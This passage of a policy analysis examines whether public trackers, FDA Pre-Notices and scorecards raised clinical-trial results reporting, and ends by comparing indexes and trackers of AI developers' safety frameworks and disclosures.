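| 2023 | 39 |
| January–September 2024 | 38 |
| October 2024–April 2026 | 63 |

The FDA sent no Pre-Notices between March 2016 and the end of February 2020. Sponsors therefore faced a public list but no official letters throughout the period over which DeVito and colleagues found that the on-time rate stayed flat.

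The early recipients included Novartis and Genzyme. Since 2020 most have been small, often little-known biotechnology companies and individual doctors who are legally responsible for their own trials. A ranking probably affects these sponsors least, so a letter can put pressure on them that a website may not.

Earlier letters also seem to work faster. Curtin and colleagues found a strong correlation between how promptly the FDA wrote and how quickly the sponsor then complied. Staff leaving and data becoming harder to retrieve could explain both this and the German finding about recent entries. The correlation could also arise because the FDA takes longest to write to the most disorganised sponsors.

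### When a sponsor ignores the letter

A sponsor that ignores a Pre-Notice can receive a Notice of Noncompliance, which can lead to daily fines. The FDA's table listed eight of these notices in July 2026, and the dates of seven can be matched with the list of Pre-Notices.

| Recipient | Pre-Notice | Notice of Noncompliance | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleron Pharma | July 2020 | April 2021 | 9 |
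| Accuitis | October 2020 | July 2021 | 9 |
| An academic investigator | July 2020 | August 2021 | 13 |
| Ocugen | July 2021 | April 2022 | 9 |
| Light Sciences Oncology | February 2022 | July 2023 | 17 |
| FADOI Foundation | September 2023 | December 2024 | 15 |
| Mezzion Pharma | December 2023 | January 2026 | 25 |

The eighth notice went to a doctor, and the table gives no date for it.

The FDA could in principle send the second letter about a month after the first, but it has taken between nine months and just over two years, and the gap has grown. The agency says this is partly because it gives extra time to sponsors who are working on the problem. That seems reasonable for a university still preparing its tables, but it is harder to apply to Acceleron, which, according to Craven, ignored the Pre-Notice.

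Formal Notices worked on sponsors that had not reported their results after the first letter, the Pre-Notice. Ramachandran and colleagues found that the first three recipients of a Notice all reported within a month. In its 2024 reply, the FDA said that all five cases up to December 2023 had been resolved. Curtin and colleagues found that sponsors responded faster to Notices than to Pre-Notices, although they had had many months to prepare their results by the time a Notice arrived.

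Unlike the early Pre-Notices, Notices of Noncompliance were public from the start. After the FDA issued the one to Acceleron, NIH recorded a violation of the law on the trial's registry entry. Ramachandran and colleagues believe this was the first time NIH had publicly acknowledged that a specific trial was in breach. A formal notice therefore both names the sponsor publicly and brings a fine closer, and there are too few cases to tell whether sponsors respond to the publicity or the threat of a fine.

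### The petition for more letters

UAEM (2023) petitioned for at least 250 Pre-Notices a year. By April 2026, the FDA had sent a total of 232 over more than twelve years.

The agency agreed in its reply that Pre-Notices are "very effective" but would not commit to a number. It argued mainly that staff have to check each trial by hand, which competes with other duties such as reviewing inspection reports. It also said it had found few breaches of the reporting rules in more than 430 inspections since 2017. That is hard to reconcile with the tracker's list of over 4,300 trials without results in October 2023, unless inspectors mostly visit sponsors that keep their records in order.

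The argument about software is sound for a formal finding or a fine, but weaker for a Pre-Notice, in which the FDA only describes a possible breach and asks the sponsor to look into it. A sponsor whose trial is exempt could reply and say so, though this would take both sides some time.

UAEM and the FDA also disagreed about which trials to prioritize. UAEM wanted the agency to start with NIH-funded trials of approved products, because patients are already taking them. The FDA gives priority to trials of unapproved products, arguing that doctors can learn about an approved drug from its label and from the agency's published reviews, which draw on much fuller data than registry entries. That argument is fair for the trials that supported the approval, but it applies less well to trials that sponsors run afterwards, whose results may never appear on the label.

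The FDA said that decisions on fines were its own, and that a sponsor that lost its hearing could appeal to a departmental board and then to a federal court.

In response to the petition, the FDA posted every past Pre-Notice letter on 4 December 2023 and promised to add new ones each quarter. It said that publication might itself increase compliance, but nobody seems to have compared response rates before and after that date. The number of letters nearly doubled in 2023, the year of the petition, and has since stayed at a little over forty a year.

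The documents that UAEM obtained under freedom of information law include NIH's enforcement plans and its letters to parties in breach. UAEM says they show that NIH also knew Pre-Notices bring rapid compliance.

### A campaign with the tracker's data

UAEM then wrote to sponsors itself, using the FDAAA TrialsTracker to pick 39 with serious backlogs and urging them to report. According to UAEM, their overall compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. Several institutions improved notably after the group contacted them, while others did not change or got worse.

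UAEM does not say in its summary whether the 2.17% is a gain in percentage points or a relative increase. For a sponsor that had reported 60% of its due trials, a gain of 2.17 points would bring the rate to 62.2%, and a relative increase of 2.17% would bring it to 61.3%. The difference hardly matters because both gains are small. A sponsor with 50 due trials gains two points by posting results for one more trial.

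The summary also mentions no comparison group. UAEM chose sponsors with many overdue trials. These sponsors had the most room to improve and would have posted some late results anyway. But the tracker's overall rate barely moved over four months in the winter of 2023–24, so a two-point gain in a similar time may reflect a small effect of the letters. The FDA, which unlike UAEM could threaten fines, got a far larger response to its letters, even allowing for the fact that its figure covers only the trials named in a letter while UAEM's covers a sponsor's whole record.

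### The reminders of March 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, an approach closer to Maruani's experiment. The agency described the messages as an extra step before it considered any further action, so they rank below a Pre-Notice. The number of recipients was more than nine times the number of Pre-Notices the agency had sent since 2013.

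Two years earlier, the agency had told UAEM that it had to check each trial by hand. Its new kind of letter took less work but was less precise, and Citeline's *The FDA and trial results* advised recipients to check whether their results were still in review and whether any certificate of delay was current.

Recipients averaged fewer than one and a half trials each, so most of the messages must have gone to people or companies with a single overdue trial.

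Neither the FDA nor anyone else appears to have published how many recipients then posted results. Earlier evidence gives a very wide range: the messages brought in about 300 extra sets of results if sponsors responded as they did to Maruani's emails, and over 2,700 if they responded as they did to Pre-Notices. The higher figure is unlikely because the messages were milder and less carefully aimed than Pre-Notices. According to Al-Faruque (2026), *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, the FDA did not share details of the messages. It also wrote to everyone at once, which leaves no uncontacted group for comparison. An outsider could still compare how many overdue results reached the registry that spring with the numbers in earlier years.

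How well such a message works depends partly on why sponsors miss deadlines. Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, blamed deliberate suppression, but lawyers who advise sponsors blame disorganisation. Wicks and Clissold write that suppression may explain a few cases, but in their experience the usual causes are staff turnover, unclear responsibility or a sponsor that no longer exists. Stephanie Agu and Heidi Gertner of the law firm Hogan Lovells told Al-Faruque that many researchers don't know about the duty to report results, or think about journal publication and forget the registry. Lawyers have an interest in presenting their clients as forgetful, but university staff told STAT much the same in 2015.

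Maruani's email reminders fixed only about one in ten cases, which suggests that forgetting was not the whole problem. Some of those emails may have gone unread, and awareness of the law was probably lower then. Still, the stronger response to Pre-Notices suggests that many sponsors either knew about the duty or could have met it quickly once they thought someone with power over them was watching. The threat of a fine seems to have been enough, even though the FDA had never imposed one.

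The agency kept making that threat in 2026. Russo reported October letters to Duchesnay and Addex, and if those are the only formal notices since July, the total is ten.

No fine is on record. The FDA told UAEM that it had not pursued one by December 2023, and the penalties column in its table of notices was still empty in July 2026. The two October letters gave their recipients 30 days to act, so the agency could not have sought a fine from either company before November 2026.

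## How much of the rise naming caused

After the trackers opened, the overall reporting rate rose from about 50% to over 81% in Europe by April 2022, and from 64% to 77% in the United States by early 2024. It is hard to say how much of the rise the trackers caused, because other people were pressing the same sponsors at the same time and no published study appears to estimate the effect of either Oxford tracker directly. The evidence consists of comparisons that were not designed to measure this effect and two studies of naming in other settings, one of drug companies and one of American workplaces.

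### Three explanations

Some people credit the rise to publicity itself. In *The TrialsTracker*, Powell-Smith, Goldacre and colleagues (2016) introduced the first Oxford site as a form of audit, which they called an important tool for improving quality. On this view, managers care how their organisation compares with its rivals, and a public list lets anyone see who is behind. If the list updates, a hospital also has a reason to post its results without being threatened, because its ranking improves at once. Axson et al. (2021) make the case most firmly, writing that their scorecard of drug companies has proven effective at "catalysing improvements".

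Others think a list changes little until somebody with power over the sponsor uses it. Keestra and colleagues presume that British universities did so well largely because Parliament took up the issue and wrote to them. DeVito and colleagues, who made the tracker, blamed poor American compliance on a lack of enforcement and claimed only that public audit "may help" until enforcement came.

The remaining explanation is that staff, clearer guidance and the prospect of stricter law caused the rise, and the trackers only recorded it. Posting results takes about a week of someone's time, so a sponsor embarrassed by a tracker still needs staff to do the work. *Reporting bias in clinical trials* relays NIH's view that registrations and results submissions have grown since the Final Rule and should keep growing with outreach and education.

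### Britain: one rise and many causes

British universities had the steepest rise and faced pressure from the most sources. Keestra and colleagues compared October 2018 with June 2021. Between those dates, the universities faced the MPs' report, the letters from the committee's chair, the Bennett Institute's spreadsheet, a reminder from the European agencies, several campaigns and a new national transparency strategy. The tracker had opened a few weeks before the first date, so the "before" figure already included any early effect it had.

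This comparison shows that the combined pressure worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every university faced nearly all of it at nearly the same time. The causes also depended on one another, since the MPs drew on the Oxford group's findings and the tracker showed universities which trials the letters were about. If universities would have ignored the tracker without the letters, and could not have acted on the letters without the tracker, the credit can't sensibly be split between the two.

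On 10 January 2019, around the time the letters went out, the 28 British universities with results due had posted them for about 40% of their trials. The 20 universities in the other study had posted 51% the previous October. This probably wasn't a real fall, because the groups differ and a university's figures get worse at first when it corrects its old records. But universities had made little visible progress in the tracker's first four months, and almost all of the rise to 93% came after the letters. That timing favours the view that power matters. It doesn't prove it, since a university that started on its backlog the day the tracker opened might also have had little to show by January. King's College London, at least, was improving before the committee wrote to it.

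### Britain against the rest of Europe

The same tracker listed sponsors across Europe, but only the British ones faced a parliamentary committee. Dal-Ré and colleagues' figures for large non-commercial sponsors allow a rough comparison of the two groups.

| Large non-commercial sponsors | January 2018 | May 2021 | Gain | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 42% | 94% | 52 points | 90% |
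| Other countries | 6% | 43% | 37 points | 39% |

Britain's gain was only 15 points larger than the other group's, which makes the committee's influence look minor. But Britain closed more than twice as large a share of its gap. The two measures give different answers because the groups started so far apart, and the data give no basis for choosing between them.

British sponsors already had much higher rates in January 2018, eight months before the tracker opened, and whatever put them ahead may also have helped them respond later. The other countries were also under pressure, as campaigners wrote to their universities and several of their regulators began chasing results. The 37 points are therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the tracker's own effect in those countries.

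Keestra and colleagues compare the British average of 91% with an estimated 28% at 26 major European institutions. This comparison is weaker because it does not account for where either group began.

British universities' low rate of posting results on ClinicalTrials.gov, which the MPs had not asked about, is also weak evidence for political pressure. In October 2020, Keestra and colleagues found that thirty universities had posted results there within about a year for only 26 of 1,634 due trials (1.6%), and later for another 140. But most of those trials were not on any tracker at the time, and American law did not cover them. All three explanations predict a low rate under those conditions, so this contrast doesn't distinguish among them.

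### American sponsors, named but not fined

The United States looks like the cleaner test, because the tracker named sponsors there for years while the FDA fined nobody. But the tracker and the first deadlines under the Final Rule arrived within a month of each other, so there is no earlier period to compare against.

The closest available comparison is the 2015 audit by Anderson and colleagues, which found that sponsors had reported 13.4% of trials on time. The Lancet count for 2019 was 40.9%, and the rate had already stopped changing by July 2018, so most of the improvement seems to have come before the tracker could have had much effect. The audit included many trials that were probably exempt, so the true improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The comparison is still the best American evidence that rules and staff raised reporting without the tracker. Naming may also have contributed,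 because STAT had published its own list of institutions in December 2015.

After that the on-time rate stayed near 40% while the overall rate kept rising. Clearing a backlog has this effect. If a hospital has reported 41 of its 100 due trials on time and 23 late, posting the other 36 raises its overall rate from 64% to 100% but leaves its on-time rate at 41%. So the flat on-time rate is evidence that naming didn't reduce lateness, but it doesn't show how much naming helped to clear the backlog.

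In UAEM's study of 40 large American universities, about 93% of due trials had results in 2021, the same share as at the British universities that year. The American universities reached that rate under an unenforced law, and no committee had summoned them. A high reporting rate therefore does not require a parliamentary inquiry, and Britain's 93% looks less exceptional. The American universities also had campaigners pressing them, NIH grants to protect and new staff, so their reporting rate doesn't show what a website can do alone.

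### Staff and guidance

There is good evidence from single institutions that support staff make a difference. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* followed 473 Swiss trials that had to register. Investigators supported by a specialist trials unit registered 99% of their trials. Those who had not registered cited lack of time, lack of knowledge and lack of enforcement by ethics committees, so their reasons included weak pressure as well as weak support.

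Help with registration did not lead to reported results, though. Only about 3% of completed investigator-led trials in the Swiss study had results in a registry, compared with 54% of industry trials. Researchers who seek out a trials unit are probably better organised to begin with, so the 99% may overstate the support's effect.

NIH's growing number of submissions is poor evidence that guidance caused the rise, because the number of due trials was growing too. In Europe, the prospect of stricter law is also a weak explanation. The binding regulation applied to trials on the new registry, so it gave universities little reason to post results for a trial that finished in 2010, yet many did.

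A bigger difficulty is that staff and naming overlap as explanations. If a university hires someone to chase missing results because it looked bad on a public list, naming worked through the new employee. Only institutions that acted before the trackers opened can show what staff do independently, and even there the two effects mix, because the staff later used the tracker.

### A scorecard that warned companies first

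The non-profit Bioethics International (2019) announced that its Good Pharma Scorecard had improved data sharing by large drug companies. The scorecard ranks companies by how openly they handle the trials behind their newly approved drugs. A company's score combines the public availability of its results, its compliance with legal requirements and its sharing of individual patient data, averaged over its medicines approved that year (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Score*, 2019). Novo Nordisk and Roche/Genentech tied for first in 2019 with 100%.

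The claim of improvement comes from a 2019 BMJ paper by Miller, Ross and colleagues, *Sharing of clinical trial data and results reporting practices among large pharmaceutical companies*. They scored companies that had new drugs approved in the United States in 2015, then gave them time to amend their policies before publishing the ranking. Over that time, the share of large companies that met the standard for sharing patient-level data with outside researchers rose from 25% to 33%.

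That is a small gain. Both percentages are possible only in a group of at least twelve companies, and in a group of twelve they differ by one company. The study had no comparison group, and Miller and colleagues describe it as a descriptive study and a pilot.

Still, the design has the merit that the companies faced no legal penalty for a poor score, so any change must have come from the prospect of a bad ranking or from what the scoring taught them. Those two causes are hard to separate, because a company that learns its policy lacks a deadline can add one without feeling shamed. The BMJ's *Data sharing in clinical trials* (2019) reports such a change at Novartis, which had set no timetable before and then committed to sharing data by six months after a drug's approval or 18 months after the trial's end. Amending a policy also takes far less work than posting results for dozens of old trials,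 so even a clear effect on policies would be weak evidence that naming reduces backlogs.

The same BMJ article mentions a larger change. The median share of patient trials with public results a year after approval rose from 87% for drugs approved in 2012 to 100% for drugs approved in 2015. The scorecard first appeared in 2015, when reporting among large companies was already improving, so it can have influenced only the end of that period.

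### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

Matthew Johnson, an economist at Duke University, had a much better test in *Regulation by Shaming* (American Economic Review, 2020). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces and fines those that break its safety rules. In May 2009 its headquarters told the regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. Johnson studied how a release about one workplace affected neighbouring workplaces.

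Comparing factories on either side of the cutoff is fair because one with a $41,000 penalty is much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA is more likely to publicise the first. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers could not aim to stay just below it. Because the releases went to local newspapers and trade magazines, Johnson counted the violations that inspectors found over the next three years at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres.

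The regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at the neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff than at the neighbours of those just below it. To estimate the effect of a release itself, Johnson essentially divided 0.40 by 0.24, which gives about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. The average was 2.3, so a release cut violations at nearby workplaces by 73%.

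The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, or from under 20% of the average to more than 100%. The effect was also smaller farther away, at 0.84 fewer violations within 10 kilometres and 0.66 within 50. But some good checks support the estimate. In his 2017 draft, Johnson tried the same calculation with invented cutoffs and found no effect. For the years before 2009, he found an effect only in the two regions that had already been using the $40,000 rule.

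The study became known for its claim that one press release does as much as 210 inspections to get employers to follow the rules. The draft had put the number at 40 or more, counting only neighbouring workplaces within 5 kilometres, and the later figure presumably covers many more. By either figure, press releases were a very cheap way to improve compliance.

Johnson's results help to decide between the explanations. Workplaces on both sides of the cutoff had paid similar penalties, so publicity caused the difference. Nearby employers cut the kinds of violation described in the press release and other kinds by the same amount, 0.22 each, which suggests they were not just learning which rules inspectors cared about. Publicity had a clear effect only where workers could act on it. In areas with strong unions, a release led to 1.77 fewer violations at workplaces within 10 kilometres. In areas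 with weak unions, it had no measurable effect, though the margin of error allows for a drop of about one violation.

Customers can apply pressure too. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations. The former head of OSHA told Johnson that companies' lawyers said their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

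All this suggests that a list needs somebody who can act on it. Trial sponsors face no equivalent of a union, because the patients who would benefit from prompt results mostly don't know that results are missing and have no bargaining power. Funders, regulators and parliaments are the nearest substitutes.

The study has an important limit as a guide to trackers, because each OSHA release also announced a substantial penalty. Neighbouring employers may have learned that OSHA does fine people, which nobody could learn from the American tracker. Johnson argues against this interpretation, partly because the publicised workplaces also improved, and they already knew about the fines. That improvement is his shakiest result, though. Those workplaces had 1.40 fewer violations across all later inspections, but the reduction shrank to 0.64, well within the range of chance, when he left out inspections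 that followed complaints or accidents.

The publicity also reached employers who had not looked for it, through local newspapers, whereas people have to visit a tracker to see it. Johnson found that releases had about three times the effect in places where the main newspaper served fewer postal areas, and such papers were more likely to run the story.

Every comparison has a serious flaw, and none shows what percentage of the rise naming caused. Together they suggest that the trackers alone mostly helped willing institutions find and clear old trials, and did little to get sponsors to report on time. The fastest gains came when someone with power over a sponsor also took an interest. The private Pre-Notices support this, since they brought in results within weeks and, for most of their history, without any publicity.

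### A study that would settle it

Researchers could use existing data to test whether up-to-date listings make sponsors report sooner. The American tracker stopped updating for about a year from February 2024, while the registry went on recording when sponsors submitted results. If the listings have an effect, sponsors should have posted overdue results more slowly during the gap and faster after it ended in March 2025. The test could miss an effect, because sponsors who never noticed the stale data would have behaved as usual.

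The European tracker's front page shows only sponsors with at least 50 registered trials, so Johnson's method would compare sponsors just above that cutoff with those just below. Only about 130 sponsors were above it in 2021, so there may be too few near it for a clear answer. Readers could also search for sponsors below the cutoff, so the comparison would measure the effect of appearing on the front page, not the effect of being listed at all.

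An experiment would be better, and a suitable set of trials exists. A federal court ruled in February 2020 that reporting duties also covered trials from 2007 to 2017, which the American tracker leaves out. A team adding them could publish the sponsors' names in stages, in random order, while its software tracked everyone's reporting from the start. With four groups, it could separate the explanations:

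| Group | What the sponsor receives | What it tests, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Nothing yet | – |
| Private list | A list of its own overdue trials | Whether information is enough |
| Public list | The same list, published under its name | What publicity adds |
| Public list and letter | The same, plus a letter from a regulator or funder | What power adds |

In Maruani's reminder experiment, the control group posted 14% of its overdue results within six months. If the waiting group did the same, the team would need about 240 sponsors per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 24%, and about 860 per group for a rise to 19%. These figures assume one overdue trial per sponsor, which seems roughly typical based on the FDA's March 2026 mailing.

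Sponsors in the waiting group might see their rivals on the site and act before their turn, as the neighbours in Johnson's study did, and the experiment would then understate the effect of naming. The team could reduce the problem by randomising groups of similar sponsors together, such as all the universities in one state, but it would need more sponsors. Some people would also object to holding back names that the public has a right to know, but the delay would be a few months, for trials whose results have been missing for years.

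Every trial in that set is already overdue, so the experiment could measure only how well naming gets late results reported. To test whether naming makes sponsors report on time, researchers would need a registry that no tracker yet covers. They would also have to wait more than a year after publishing the first names, because they would need to judge sponsors on trials that finished after the list appeared.

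## Trackers and indexes of AI developers' disclosures (2023–2026)

No public registry like ClinicalTrials.gov lists the models that AI developers are training, so anyone who wants to know what a company has left out must first decide what it should disclose. Since 2023 several groups have done this. Most of them built an index, which scores companies on many criteria and depends partly on judgement. A tracker needs an obligation with a deadline. Before laws such as California's SB 53 took effect, the closest thing to such an obligation was a promise that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

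Two of the six main efforts follow up on that promise. The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, publishes the Seoul Commitment Tracker (2025), and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The other four score companies. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). SaferAI, a French non-profit, publishes ratings, and one person ran the website AI Lab Watch without funding.

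| Effort | What it checks | Who judges | How companies can respond | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Whether 16 companies published the frameworks they promised, and how good these are | The Midas Project | No stage described | February 2025 |
| METR's list | Which companies have published a framework | Nobody, as it gives no scores | Not needed | Since February 2025, updated in 2026 |
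| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 100 disclosures about a company's main model | University researchers | Submit a report, contest scores | October 2023, May 2024, December 2025 |
| AI Safety Index | 37 indicators of safety practice | A panel of seven experts | Answer a survey | Four editions, December 2024 to July 2026 |
| SaferAI's ratings | 65 criteria for safety frameworks | SaferAI's staff | No stage described | October 2024, July 2025, December 2025 |
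| AI Lab Watch | What companies do about safety | Its founder | Informal feedback | Unmaintained since September 2025 |

### The Seoul promise

At the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models. The text sets out three outcomes for companies to achieve, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. All sixteen said they would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This was the part that outsiders could check, and the deadline was 10 February 2025, when the French summit opened.

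A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will look for severe risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds one. Like trial sponsors, the signatories were on a list and were due to publish a document by a deadline, but unlike sponsors, they had no legal duty to do so.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that four more companies signed after the summit, for a total of twenty. METR's lists from 2025 show whether the companies kept their promises.

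| When a framework appeared | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Between the summit and early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (a draft) |
| Later in 2025 | NVIDIA |
| Never, but published a different document | IBM, Samsung |
| None by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

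The late signatories were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA, so ten of the original sixteen had published a framework by early 2025. On 19 February the Midas Project reported that ten of the sixteen had not fully met the promise, leaving six that had. Its count was lower partly because it found the documents published by Meta and xAI incomplete. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic.

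The Midas site is therefore partly a tracker and partly an index. Its letter grade combines a fact anyone can check, whether a company had published a framework by 10 February, with Midas's opinion of whether the framework is good enough. Midas judged the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

Even so, there is a good case for reading the documents. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills, and the final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a footnote. A program that only checked whether a document existed would have recorded the change from draft to final version as progress. The European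 trial registry had the same weakness, since a sponsor could upload a file with no results in it.

Midas first published its grades on the day of the deadline, so they can't have prompted the frameworks that companies published by then. The companies' promise may have prompted some of them, since eight companies published between the summit and early 2025. Any effect of the tracker would have come after the deadline, and there is little sign of one. None of the original signatories that lacked a framework in early 2025 had published one by December, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The only company to publish its first framework in that period was NVIDIA, which had signed late and was not among the sixteen companies in Midas's report. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) to publish full frameworks.

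These are only a handful of companies, and some may have had other reasons for holding back. But the pattern resembles American clinical trials, where a public list alone had little effect on sponsors that were not already willing to report. Officials did notice the tracker, which the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, mentions in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

METR first posted its own list on 8 February 2025, two days before the deadline. METR notes that listing a document is not an endorsement. The list doesn't grade companies, so it gives them little to respond to, and nobody seems to have linked a framework to it. It is mainly useful as a record. The 2026 list, *Published company policies*, keeps the old versions of each company's policy, including Anthropic's from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. Stelling and colleagues complain that without explanations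 of each change, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise. The archive lets anyone compare the wording, though it doesn't supply the explanations.

### Scoring the frameworks

SaferAI's ratings measure how much the frameworks commit companies to. At SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve companies with frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept. Scores run from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and firm wording earns more than a phrase such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores. For each of the 780 scores, SaferAI published the relevant quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage.

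Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and the median was 18%. Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI chose a benchmark from industries with decades of practice. An imaginary company that copied the best provision any developer had written for each criterion would get 51%, which is a better guide to what is achievable.

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24%. This advisory role is the most direct link between SaferAI and a published document, and an adviser who later marks the work is in an awkward position.

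A framework can also earn credit for promises that the company doesn't keep. xAI had committed to sharing the results of its safety tests but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. SaferAI's ratings don't reflect this failure because they cover only what frameworks contain. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations.

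SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, used a five-point scale, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that no company came close to scoring above four, the threshold for strong risk management. TIME covered the ratings under the headline *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024). By July 2025, SaferAI was using its 65 criteria and a percentage scale, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes. That month, MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported that Meta had risen from 14% to 22%.

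Between SaferAI's two rounds of ratings, Meta published its first framework, as it had promised in Seoul, and SaferAI switched from assessing everything a company had made public to assessing the framework alone. Meta's higher score in the second round probably reflects a real improvement, but the Seoul deadline explains that improvement at least as well as the first rating does.

### One hundred indicators

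The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to a tracker's method, because it scores companies on 100 specific disclosures, called indicators. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind chatbots, that companies adapt to many uses. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough about its main model. The indicators include the energy used in training and the wages paid to the people who prepare training data. The original list had 32 indicators on what goes into a model, 33 on the model itself, and 35 on how the company distributes it and how people use it.

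*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the index's method of collecting information changed over three rounds. In October 2023, the researchers scored ten companies on what they had already made public and let them contest their scores before publication. The average score was 37 out of 100 and the highest was 54.

For the second round, in May 2024, the team kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write reports on their own practices, which could include information they had never published. Fourteen companies did, and over several months the researchers asked many of them follow-up questions. The average score rose to 58 and the best to 85.

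Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. If every new disclosure earned a point, the average score would have been about 41 without them, so they account for roughly four-fifths of the rise from 37. This estimate is rough because the second round included companies that were not in the first. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information made up about half of their points. Every company that took part in both rounds published something new.

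This is the best evidence that scoring AI developers can produce disclosure. The information appeared in reports that companies wrote for the index, so there is little doubt that the index prompted them, whereas a trial result posted after a tracker opens could have had many causes. Nobody knows whether the companies would eventually have published the same facts elsewhere. It is also unclear whether they were responding to the prospect of a score or just to being asked, and the same uncertainty applies to Maruani's reminder emails about missing trial results.

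Some of the new information was more useful than the rest. Several companies disclosed for the first time how much computation they used in training, which outsiders can't reliably work out. Others explained how they enforce their usage policies or stated that they had used no human labour to create training data, but a company loses little by answering a question when it has nothing to hide.

| Edition | Companies scored | Indicators | Who compiled the information | Average | Best score |
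|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Original 100 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 40.69 | 95 |

The December 2025 average is 40 in the paper's abstract and 41 on the index's website. Some companies had become more secretive, but the 17-point drop in the average doesn't measure how much, because both the questions and the companies had changed. Stanford HAI's announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), treated the drop as a sign that companies had become more secretive.

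Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, states that the team made several indicators stricter and added new ones. The revised list has a group of indicators on what companies do after release, such as reporting misuse. It also replaces some general questions with demanding ones, for instance by requiring a company to name its five largest sources for each kind of training data. A developer that disclosed the same facts in both years could therefore have lost points.

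Four companies were new to the index, and all scored below the average: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). The other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for around half of the fall. This comparison is imperfect because the 2024 average included five companies that the 2025 edition left out.

The changes for companies in both editions are more informative.

| Company | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Wrote its own report in 2025 |
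|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | −5 | No |
| Google | −6 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | Fell by less than 10 | Yes |
| OpenAI | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | −37 | No |
| IBM and Writer | Rose | Yes |

All nine companies faced the harder list, so a fall of two or six points may reflect only the harder questions. Meta's fall, from 60 to 31, is too large to explain that way, since Amazon's score hardly moved on the same questions. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta had the highest score in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. Mistral's drop is harder to interpret because the company didn't write a report in 2025. The researchers could count only what they found in public, with some help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

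Disclosures about AI models also go out of date, whereas a trial stays reported once a hospital has posted its results. The index covers a company's current main model, so each new model starts with nothing disclosed, and a company can lose points without withdrawing any documents. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave figures for the computation, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, but in 2025 it gave none of them.

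Companies also became less willing to take part. About 74% of those the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% (seven of 23) in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) names the seven. Anthropic wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by only five points, so refusing may not lower a well-documented company's score much. The trial trackers never depended on companies' cooperation, because sponsors had to file with a registry.

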